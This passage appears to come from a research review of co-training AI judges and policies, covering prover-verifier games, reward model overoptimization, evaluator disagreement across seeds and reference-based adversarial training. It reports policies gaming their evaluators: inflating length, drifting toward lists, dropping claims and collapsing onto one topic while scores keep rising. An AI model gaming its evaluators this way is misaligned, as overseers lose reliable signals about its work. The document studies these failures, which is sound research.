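*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) proves that equilibria need not correspond to useful verifiers if strategies are less restricted than Anil and colleagues assumed. The paper restores this correspondence with a protocol in which the verifier can ask questions over several rounds and training targets the worst case instead of the average. In one test, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs had the same structure. A verifier that could only receive a message did not improve, while one that could ask questions learned to recognize matching pairs almost perfectly. One simple strategy available to it was to pick a random node in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other.

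They also had GPT-4o-mini, as the verifier, check programs for subtle bugs with help from GPT-4o. After each of eight rounds, they retrained the models on transcripts in which the verifier had been right. When the verifier trained alone or judged a debate between two provers, it accepted few programs at first and even fewer after retraining on its own correct verdicts, so the starting model's bias grew. Replacing a shrinking share of its verdicts with the true labels largely prevented this.

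The relative size of the two models also matters. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which uses math problems, a prover instructed to argue for wrong answers had more difficulty convincing a small verifier in later rounds. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

The game can also make the prover less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one model only to solve grade-school math problems, and it got 57.0% right. A prover that had to be both correct and convincing got 22.3%. They then trained a translator to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form the verifier could check, and accuracy was 56.9%. They did not test whether people found the solutions easier to follow. They suggest that the ordinary prover may also have done worse because it had no room to reason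 before writing its proof.

In all these games, the verifier trains on correct labels, which are a strong anchor. An oversight league has no comparable anchor beyond the seed.

### A judge and a policy with 4,096 possible outputs

*A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) examines what happens without such labels. The policy writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so it has only 4,096 possible outputs. Each output has a fixed true quality. The judge cannot see these values, but after its initial training its scores partly agree with them. The judge then keeps training on the policy's outputs while the policy trains on the judge's scores. With so few outputs, Sarr could compute exactly both the policy's average true quality and the judge's alignment, defined as the rank correlation between its scores and true quality over all outputs.

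Across five random starts, the policy improved sharply in the first iteration and very little after that. By the third iteration it was producing nearly the same output every time. The judge's alignment fell while its scores for the policy's outputs kept rising, so training looked successful by those scores. Most starts led to roughly the same local optimum, but one settled at a much worse point.

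Sarr compared this baseline with several changes:

| Condition | True quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Periodic resets of the judge | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with periodic correction on a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Constant correction towards true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

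Sarr's explanation is that two processes reinforce each other. The policy settles on a few outputs too early, and because the judge then receives only those, its scores for all other outputs drift. Slower judge updates give the policy time to explore while the judge is still fairly accurate. The last row uses information that no real project would have, but it shows that the world contained better outputs than the baseline found.

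The table also suggests that overall alignment is a poor guide to where the policy ends up. The frozen judge and the periodically corrected judge both have an alignment of 0.72, but quality is 1.61 with the frozen judge and 1.98 with the corrected one. The final quality of a policy optimized for high scores depends on how the judge ranks the few outputs near the top, and that ranking barely affects a correlation over 4,096 outputs.

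Frequent evaluator updates probably help when they carry information about the truth and hurt when they don't, which would reconcile the benefit of a slow judge with Bricman's requirement that the evaluator improve at least as fast as the policy. Anil and colleagues found it useful to update the verifier more often than the prover, but their verifier learns from correct labels, while Sarr's baseline judge learns only from what the policy produces. Sarr's loop also differs from an oversight league, where the policy's outputs are negative examples and the evaluator's scores for them should not keep rising.

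The differences in the table are less certain than they look. This is a toy study on a personal website, using one family of small networks, and the table gives averages over a few random starts without error bars. Sarr also tried several settings of most interventions and reported the best. One bad start can account for much of a gap between conditions. Averaging several judges removed the bad result without raising the best ones. If the four good baseline runs ended at 1.75, the mean with averaged judges, the bad one must have ended at about 0.98. Avoiding that bad result would then account for nearly half of the apparent gain from slower updates. Sarr has published the code, so it would be easy to check this with a hundred starts.

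### What exact measurement adds

Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, trained policies in small zero-sum games whose equilibria have exact formulas. In one of these, three-card Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with the lowest card, the jack, at any rate from 0 to 1/3 without changing the value of the game. Training penalized the policy for moving away from a moving reference policy, as in COMAL. When the policy started with a bluffing rate of 0.05 and the reference with 0.30, all 20 runs ended at 0.30. When Leal swapped the two, the runs ended at 0.05. In this game, the reference's starting point determined the equilibrium, and the policy's starting point had no visible effect. The choice of equilibrium makes no difference against a perfect opponent, but it does against one that folds too often.

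Exact formulas also revealed a problem that ordinary checks would have missed. In another of the games, when the step size was too large, the runs ended near different equilibria, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every run looked converged by its duality gap. One run in an earlier version of the work had landed near the predicted equilibrium by luck. With a smaller step size, all the runs agreed to three decimal places.

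Measurements like these can refute general claims. For example, Sarr's baseline shows that a judge's rising scores do not imply rising quality. The measurements are much weaker evidence of how often larger systems fail, because the size of each basin depends on the game and the networks, and a pretrained language model starts training from a very different point than a small random network. Exact measurement also requires a formula for the equilibria or for true quality, and nobody has one for human intentions. Researchers also cannot check a text evaluator's scores on every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. They have to sample outputs and look for places where evaluators disagree.

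## Experiments: evaluators trained on the same human data come apart

Researchers can find such disagreements by training several evaluators on the same human preferences, searching for outputs that one of them scores highly, and scoring those outputs with the others. Evaluators that are about equally accurate on familiar data often give their highest scores to different outputs. Much of the difference comes from the language models used to build them.

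### Optimizing against a fixed evaluator

The usual setup for studying a reward model's errors comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization.

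They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d=2$, which takes about 150 samples per question, and is back to zero at $d=4$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peak came later and was higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the first formula also fits methods that train the policy on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

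More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. In the theory behind the formula, each answer's quality is independent of every other answer's, so comparisons give no information about answers they leave out. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, but the comparisons may not determine how they generalize.

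### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Helping or Herding?* whether proxies trained on the same human preference data fail in the same way, which an experiment with a single proxy and a single gold model can't show. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of text each one saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times as a reward model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a chat, and summarizing news without contradicting the article.

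On held-out data of the familiar kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest models agreed with the human label 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 16 answers to the same prompt. The table shows how often two models chose the same one, compared with about 6% for random choices:

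| Parameters | Reddit summaries, different pretraining seeds | Reddit summaries, same pretraining seed | Chat, different pretraining seeds | Chat, same pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 45% | 70% | 41% | 62% |
| 770 million | 39% | 65% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |

Models from different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time at every size. Sharing a pretraining seed reduced disagreement less in the larger models, mainly because their fine-tuning seeds had a larger effect.

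When evaluators choose different answers, the disagreement may be minor, because the top two answers may be almost equally good. For Reddit summaries, choosing the best of 16 raised the largest reward models' own scores by 1.78 on average. Scores from other models with the same pretraining seed rose 89% as much, and scores from models with different pretraining seeds rose only 76% as much.

The disagreement grew as Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries per post from the current policy and compared how the reward models ranked them. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining seeds. Some of this fall may be harmless, because a trained policy's five summaries are probably more alike than an untrained one's, which would make them harder to rank consistently.

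### Why the pretraining seed matters more

A linear evaluator, invented here for illustration, shows how a starting model can affect the result even after the evaluator fits its data perfectly. Suppose it scores a summary as $w_a a+w_s s$, where $a$ is 1 for an accurate summary and −1 for a false one, and $s$ is 1 for a smooth summary and −1 for a clumsy one. Every training example is either accurate and smooth, with a target score of 2, or false and clumsy, with a target of −2. These examples only require that $w_a+w_s=2$. Gradient training changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays wherever it started:

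| | Starting weights $(w_a,w_s)$ | Final weights | Score of an accurate, smooth summary | Score of a smooth falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | (0.4, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) | 2 | −0.4 |
| Evaluator 2 | (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) | 2 | 0.8 |

Something similar probably happens in neural networks, although they are not linear. Fine-tuning makes fairly small changes to a model that already represents many properties of text. Where the preference data doesn't determine the reward, reward models built on the same pretrained model tend to extrapolate from the same representations. A new pretraining seed changes those representations. The T5 experiment can't separate the effect of the initial parameters from that of the text sample, because one seed controlled both.

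Fine-tuning seeds can still matter. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that reward models from five seeds had almost the same overall benchmark score (standard deviation about 0.011), but one measure of subtle preference differences varied by 0.072. For policies, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three language models on the same examples with three seeds each. The models' agreement with Democratic positions typically varied across seeds by 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method.

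Stopping training early also preserves the influence of the starting weights. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten linear scoring layers on top of one frozen language model, using the same roughly 50,000 comparisons. The ten layers often gave the same answer very different scores, and they also disagreed about how much better the preferred answer was than the rejected one. But each layer had only 2,048 weights and trained for half a pass through the data. The loss for such a layer normally has a single minimum, so longer training would probably have brought the ten much closer together. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the preference data doesn't determine the scores, but it does show that ordinary, short training may not use all the information in the data.

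### Ensembles and shared errors

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging them should help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was optimistic about this on the basis of experiments with a gold model. With human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found a more limited benefit. The table shows their chat policies trained against the smallest reward models, as scored by a much larger reward model:

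| Evaluator | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.05 | Penalty weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Average of five pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

As the KL penalty weakens, the policy trained against a single reward model gets worse. Averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds delays the decline and makes it much smaller. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds helps less because those models share more of their errors. The larger reward model learned from the same preferences and may share some errors too. With a separate language model as the judge, the largest reward models showed more overoptimization.

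Averaging did not remove errors that all the members shared. In the chat data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training, about half of the policy's replies were lists for three of the five reward models and for the ensemble average. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries, which the policy wrote to satisfy a check on factual consistency, became shorter and contained fewer numbers, because making fewer claims leaves less room for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that differences between ensemble members' scores are useful in borderline cases, but that the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data.

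This is a problem for Bricman's plan to measure disagreement between leagues trained on resampled seeds. If those leagues all started from one pretrained model, we would expect them to differ less than the T5 models, which still shared a bias toward lists.

Banerjee and colleagues used disagreement differently, strengthening the KL penalty on answers where their ten scores varied most. They trained 80 policies with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one, all against the average of the same ten scores. A larger reward model rated 29% of the policies trained with the ordinary penalty worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% of those trained with the new one. But the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, so the new penalty was also several times stronger overall, and a uniformly stronger penalty might have done as well. Whatever the reason for the improvement, the results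 show that even a fixed evaluator can lead to noticeably different policies.

### Values inherited from the base model

Two T5 models with different seeds are still similar, whereas developers usually choose between base models from different companies, with different training data and designs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares how ten leading public reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that a Llama-based reward model ranked variations of "Freedom" highest, while a Gemma-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked variations of "Love" highest.

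The new study used word lists that psychologists had validated for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, a medium effect by the usual convention. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For positive prompts, Llama models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, and ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower.

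Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities that the pretrained language models gave these words, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical preferences and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. In a second dataset, removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, kept its stronger preference for communion even after 100,000 comparisons. A public pair of reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000, though their developers had used a technique that by design preserves some of the base model's abilities.

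These numbers are only a rough guide to how much data a developer would need. One-word answers are unlike ordinary use, and the controlled comparisons used fixed seeds, so they don't show how much the gap varies from run to run. But the split also appears in ten reward models from several developers, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Unlike the excess of lists, "Freedom" and "Love" are both reasonable answers, and typical preference data contain little that would favor one over the other.

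The policy's starting model also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a language model, one trained on safety-related data in the last part of pretraining and the other on different data. Both then learned to find greatest common divisors, with a program checking the answers, and reached similar accuracy (59.4% and 58.7%). During this training, the version without the safety data became 16.9 percentage points less likely to refuse requests, compared with 6.1 points for the other. The evaluator was correct and identical for both, but it scored only arithmetic, so their other behavior depended on the starting models and the training dynamics.

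### Fresh labels in every round

Developers can also correct the reward model as the policy changes. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrain the reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, and the coefficients stay the same, the total gain is

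$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied new labels each round. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank each round, and the improvement leveled off after about three rounds, roughly as the formula would suggest. In the first round, policies that moved far from the starting model had negative gold scores. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the original model each round had positive gold scores even at that distance. Keeping all the old labels worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample.

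The formula assumes that each round continues from where the policy stopped, but this worked worst in practice. Policies that had overoptimized in an early round mostly failed to recover, even with a better reward model, because they had lost much of the variety in their outputs. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies led to improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

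It is less clear whether fresh labels make separate runs more alike. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for most methods and plotted the individual runs, but did not measure whether the spread between them shrank. Fresh labels combined with restarts probably reduce the spread in quality, since they prevent the worst collapses. Without restarts, each policy continues from the last, so a bad first round can keep a run far behind the others. Runs with the same gold score may still produce policies that behave differently, because many policies can earn that score.

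Perdomo and colleagues give a condition for a unique stable model, but Wolf and colleagues point out that the policy generally responds too strongly to meet it. Wolf and colleagues also started each of their reward models from the same checkpoint, so any bias in that checkpoint entered every round.

### From frozen evaluators to co-training

Except in the iterated experiments, the evaluators stayed fixed while the policy trained. This makes the starting model's influence easy to measure, but co-training could reduce or increase it. In the linear example, a policy trained against Evaluator 2 may discover smooth falsehoods, because that evaluator scores them at 0.8. If a person then scores one at −2, the data determine both weights, and every evaluator ends at $w_a=2$ and $w_s=0$ wherever it started. Wolf and colleagues' gold model supplies this kind of information. With such labels, disagreements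 between evaluators matter less over time, because the policy's search brings the outputs they disagree on into the training data.

An oversight league labels outputs only by source, which should be enough to correct some of the shared errors. If half the policy's replies are lists and few of the seed examples are, an evaluator that keeps training will easily learn to score lists lower, so experiments with frozen reward models probably overstate this problem for a league. Source labels can also mislead. Suppose the evaluator in the linear example trains on accurate, smooth summaries, half from the seed with a target of 2 and half from the policy with a target of −2. It also trains on smooth falsehoods from the policy, with a target of −2. The best fit is $w_a=1$ and $w_s=-1$. This evaluator correctly ranks the accurate, smooth summary above the falsehood, with scores of 0 and −2, but it scores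 an accurate, clumsy summary even higher, at 2.

Co-training could also amplify an inherited preference. If developers add highly rated outputs to the positive examples, a Gemma-based evaluator's preference for communion could shape the policy's answers, which could then become training data. To measure either effect, researchers could put Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models through several rounds of co-training without new human labels. They could then check whether the models agree more or less often than before on which of 16 answers is best, using a fixed set of answers that none of the policies wrote.

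## Experiments: language models trained against a judge of reference answers

Several research groups have co-trained language models roughly as Bricman proposed, with a fixed set of reference answers as the seed. When a question has one short answer, training the policy against a large enough judge can work about as well as training it against a real checker. In open-ended writing, the policy learns to resemble the references, even if that means inventing results.

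### Reinforced Adversarial Learning

The simplest version of the loop is Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which researchers at the company Edison Scientific present in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. The policy and the judge are separate language models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each round has five steps:

1. The policy reads a prompt and writes 8 or 16 answers, reasoning before each one.
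2. The judge reads the prompt $x$ and one answer $y$, but not the reasoning, and estimates the probability $D(x,y)$ that the answer is a reference.
3. The policy receives this probability as its reward, or zero if the answer is in the wrong format.
4. An update makes the policy more likely to write answers that scored above the average for their prompt, with the usual KL penalty.
5. The judge trains on the references and the policy's new answers, labeled by source.

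The update in step 4 subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 become 1, 1, −1 and −1, as do rewards of 0.31, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.29. Even small differences between the judge's scores can therefore steer the policy.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use the same kind of reward together with a checker, and they work out what it optimizes. Let $p$ and $g$ again be each answer's share among the references and among the policy's outputs. If the judge always gave the best possible scores, the policy's average reward would be

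$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)\,g(y)}{p(y)+g(y)}=\frac12-\frac14\sum_y\frac{(p(y)-g(y))^2}{p(y)+g(y)}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. The average reward therefore peaks at 1/2, when the policy matches the references exactly. The policy in the earlier GAN table, which wrote a smooth falsehood half the time, would earn an average reward of 1/3. A reward based on the judge's log odds could grow without limit, which tends to make policy updates erratic.

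A policy learns little from a judge that confidently rejects everything it writes. RAL therefore has an update gate, which skips the judge's training updates while a running average of the judge's accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%, but never skips more than 50 in a row. Bricman also thought the policy would learn only if the evaluator's lead stayed small, and the gate keeps it small. Even a judge that could identify every correct answer would be above 75% only while the policy was right less than half the time, because it couldn't distinguish the policy's correct answers from the references.

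For their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, the Edison researchers added a replay buffer and an averaged judge. The buffer fills a third of each judge batch with answers from the policy's last 500 updates, paired with their references, to keep the judge trained against earlier tricks. The averaged judge, which provides the policy's rewards, is a second copy of the judge that moves 0.5% of the way towards the trained copy at each update. A change in the trained judge takes about 140 updates to have half its effect on the rewards.

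### Short answers and a hidden checker

In three of the tasks in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, a program could check the answers, but RAL used it only for measurement. The policy had to multiply two four-digit numbers, combine three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target (Countdown-Code), or work out a molecule's formula from a line of text that encodes its structure. Each task came with 15,000 to 20,000 references. The table shows the share of correct answers, except that the Countdown-Code score also gives 0.2 for a readable submission that fails:

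| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy size (parameters) | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
| Imitating the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Reward from a checker | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Checker's reward times judge's | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the policy | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 (4 billion) | 0.878 (32 billion) | 0.816 (32 billion) |

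On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the larger judge's lead over the checker is within the margin of error, which is about 0.02 for each score. RAL also trained for longer than the checker runs, so it is safer to say that it matched the checker than that it beat it. Its lead on molecular formulas is well outside the margin. When all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, a checker gives them the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, while a judge can still score near misses higher. But plain imitation did better than either on molecular formulas.

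Imitation failed at multiplication, probably because the references contain no intermediate steps and such a small model can't multiply four-digit numbers in one step. RAL's policy learned to write out its own steps, although the judge scored only the result.

The references in these tasks allow few competing interpretations. The product of 1,234 and 5,678 is 7,006,652, and a crude judge that looked only at the length and the last digit would also accept 7,006,552. Once the policy produced such near misses, they would become negative examples in the judge's training. Since no reference contains a wrong product, training would then reward the judge for checking the other digits. Bricman was counting on this mechanism, and the conditions for it are met here, because the judge can see the two numbers and could in principle work out the answer.

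Labeling by source also does little harm here. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the best judge scores the right answer $1/1.9$, or 0.53, and every wrong answer 0, yet it identifies the source correctly only 55% of the time. In the multiplication runs, the judges' accuracy at identifying the source fell towards 50%, but their scores still tracked how far off the answers were.

However, the judge also got information about the standard from its instructions. Those for multiplication describe a reference as the exact product, and those for Countdown-Code list the rules that a valid solution must follow. A pretrained model that understands these instructions starts out close to the intended reading of the standard. The instructions for molecular formulas are more neutral. They give the question and tell the judge only to decide whether the answer is a reference or model-generated. RAL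 still beat the checker there, so it doesn't always need such a strong hint.

### Judge size and what the judge can see

A larger judge gave better results on all three tasks when the policy and references were the same. On Countdown-Code, policies trained with smaller judges stopped improving or got worse, while the policy trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge was still improving after thousands of steps. The larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the errors more closely. Bricman's requirement that the evaluator be more capable than the policy seems sensible given these results, though the update gate kept the larger judges from getting too far ahead of the policy.

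*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which a larger judge did not help. In its method, GAD, a small chat model (the policy) learns from the answers of a stronger model, GPT-5-Chat, and the judge learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the policy's. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered a 3-billion-parameter policy's score from 48.9 to 47.8, on a scale where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, a 14-billion-parameter judge made almost no difference.

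Part of the explanation may be that GAD trains its judge on every batch, with no update gate, so a larger judge can quickly learn to recognize everything the policy writes. A judge can also start out too weak. When Ye and colleagues skipped the judge's initial training, the policy did no better than with imitation alone. The tasks also differ. A small judge can recognize the source of a chat answer by its style, but a judge must be able to do some arithmetic to detect a wrong product.

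Damani and colleagues trained a policy on 22,000 human repairs of faulty programs, a task in which style is easy to judge and correctness is hard. With only the judge's reward, the policy learned to make small edits, as people do, but it did not fix more bugs. When they multiplied the judge's reward by the result of the program's tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. A policy trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs. In principle the references distinguished working repairs from broken ones, but the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning, apparently did not detect the difference.

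Showing the judge less can help. In R-AIRL, the method of Fanconi and colleagues, the judge reads the whole solution, so style can reveal its source. When the labels depended only on source, a 3-billion-parameter policy solved 31% of grade-school math problems. When they also depended on whether the final answer matched the expert's, it solved 56%, and the correlation between the judge's rewards and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. For short answers, comparing with the expert's answer works much like a checker and gives the judge the information that, in Shimi's objection, the seed lacks. RAL probably managed with source labels because its judge saw no reasoning, only a bare number with almost no style to reveal the source.

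With the better labels, R-AIRL beat imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, but it still fell short of training with a real checker. On the same math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8% with R-AIRL and 89.0% with a checker. When the judge scored every token instead of only the end of the solution, accuracy was 38.4%. In some runs the learned reward kept rising without any lasting gain in accuracy, so here, as in Sarr's small world, a rising reward is not reliable evidence of improvement.

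### A critic that compares two answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method in which the evaluator, called the critic, sees the expert's answer next to the policy's. A single language model serves as both policy and critic. The critic reasons about the two answers, then picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. On math problems, the critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, and the policy gets 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

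The critic compares answers in pairs and can declare ties to reduce noise in the reward near equilibrium. Once the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, a critic that must pick a winner can only guess, so equally good answers earn 0 or 1 at random. If ties are allowed, the critic does better to declare one unless it is more than 55% sure of the winner, and the policy gets a steady reward of 0.6. RAL avoids this noise without pairs by using the judge's probability as the reward instead of a sampled verdict, so an unsure judge gives every good answer about 0.5.

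The tie option also means the game is no longer zero-sum. The two roles receive a total reward of 1 for a decisive verdict and 1.15 for a tie. A critic that can't tell the answers apart maximizes its reward by always declaring a tie, which gives the policy no training signal. This happened when Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict. In normal training, the share of ties settled at around 70%. The final 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved only about 41% of its test problems, so many of these ties probably involved a wrong answer.

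Cai and colleagues tested RARO on an arithmetic puzzle, in which the policy must combine four numbers to make 24, and on a broad collection of math problems called DeepMath:

| Task and policy size | Imitation | RARO | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

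RARO came close to the checker on Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The gap was wider on DeepMath, where checking often means solving the problem again. RARO's policy and critic share a model, so the critic is never larger than the policy. RAL also fell short of the checker on multiplication and Countdown-Code when its judge was the same size as the policy, so part of RARO's gap may be due to the size of its critic.

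They also removed one component at a time on DeepMath, using the smallest model:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic does not reason | 35.9% |
| No replay of old answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the first two losses could be chance. The last loss is more convincing because the training curves show what went wrong. Without old answers in its training data, the critic forgot the policy's earlier tricks, and the policy cycled through them. The critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic called everything a tie. Oversight leagues risk the same rock-paper-scissors cycling, and Bricman's proposal to train on old adversarial examples is a reasonable remedy.

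The critic remained useful after training, unlike the discriminator at the ideal GAN equilibrium. Using it in a knockout tournament to choose among 16 answers from the largest policy raised accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%. Fanconi and colleagues' judges also improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings when picking the best of 16 solutions. These results are encouraging for oversight leagues, whose purpose is to produce an evaluator. But both tests used problems with known answers, and the candidates came from ordinary sampling rather than from a policy searching for the evaluator's mistakes.

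### Frozen and co-trained judges

For a more open-ended task, *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* used 5,000 abstracts of biomedical papers as references. The prompt asked for a plausible research abstract without mentioning biomedicine, but RAL's policy came to write almost entirely about biomedical topics. The variety of its abstracts fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

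The Edison researchers also trained a policy against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They showed the judge one real and one generated abstract, told it that the real ones were biomedical, and asked which was real. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The policy had lost its variety and was writing about ecology instead of biomedicine. A judge that kept training would soon have corrected this, because if a theme makes up 98% of the policy's abstracts and 1% of the references, the best score a judge can give it is about 0.01.

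The comparison overstates the effect of freezing, because the judges differed in other ways. Haiku was a different model, had never trained on the references, and gave all-or-nothing rewards. GAD provides a fairer test. Ye and colleagues trained a judge on the references and on answers from a frozen copy of the policy, then used that judge as a fixed reward model. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, several times the length of a typical answer from GPT-5-Chat. When the judge kept training, they saw no such exploitation over the whole run.

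The co-trained policy didn't converge to the references either. In the main test, the largest GAD policy's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat and 322 for the same model before training. A judge can easily detect length, so this difference would have disappeared at the ideal equilibrium. GPT-4o rated the policy's answers slightly above GPT-5-Chat's, 52.1 to 51.7, which may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. Ye and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to keep by GPT-4o's scores and an acceptable length, so what looks like the game's endpoint is partly the result of selection criteria outside the game.

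They also ran a small simulation that shows how the training method can determine the endpoint. The reference distribution had several peaks over ten possible outputs, but the policy could produce only one. With the same references, the policy spread itself across all the outputs when trained by imitation and concentrated on a region it could match well when trained against a judge.

### Grant abstracts and invented findings

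RAL's most ambitious test used about 20,000 abstracts of research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The policy, with 32 billion parameters, received only a grant's title and had to write a plausible abstract, and the judge had 235 billion parameters. To measure success, evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick out the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, where 50% would mean that they could not tell:

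| Source of the abstract | Human experts | Five language models, average |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same policy before training | 44% | 4% or less |
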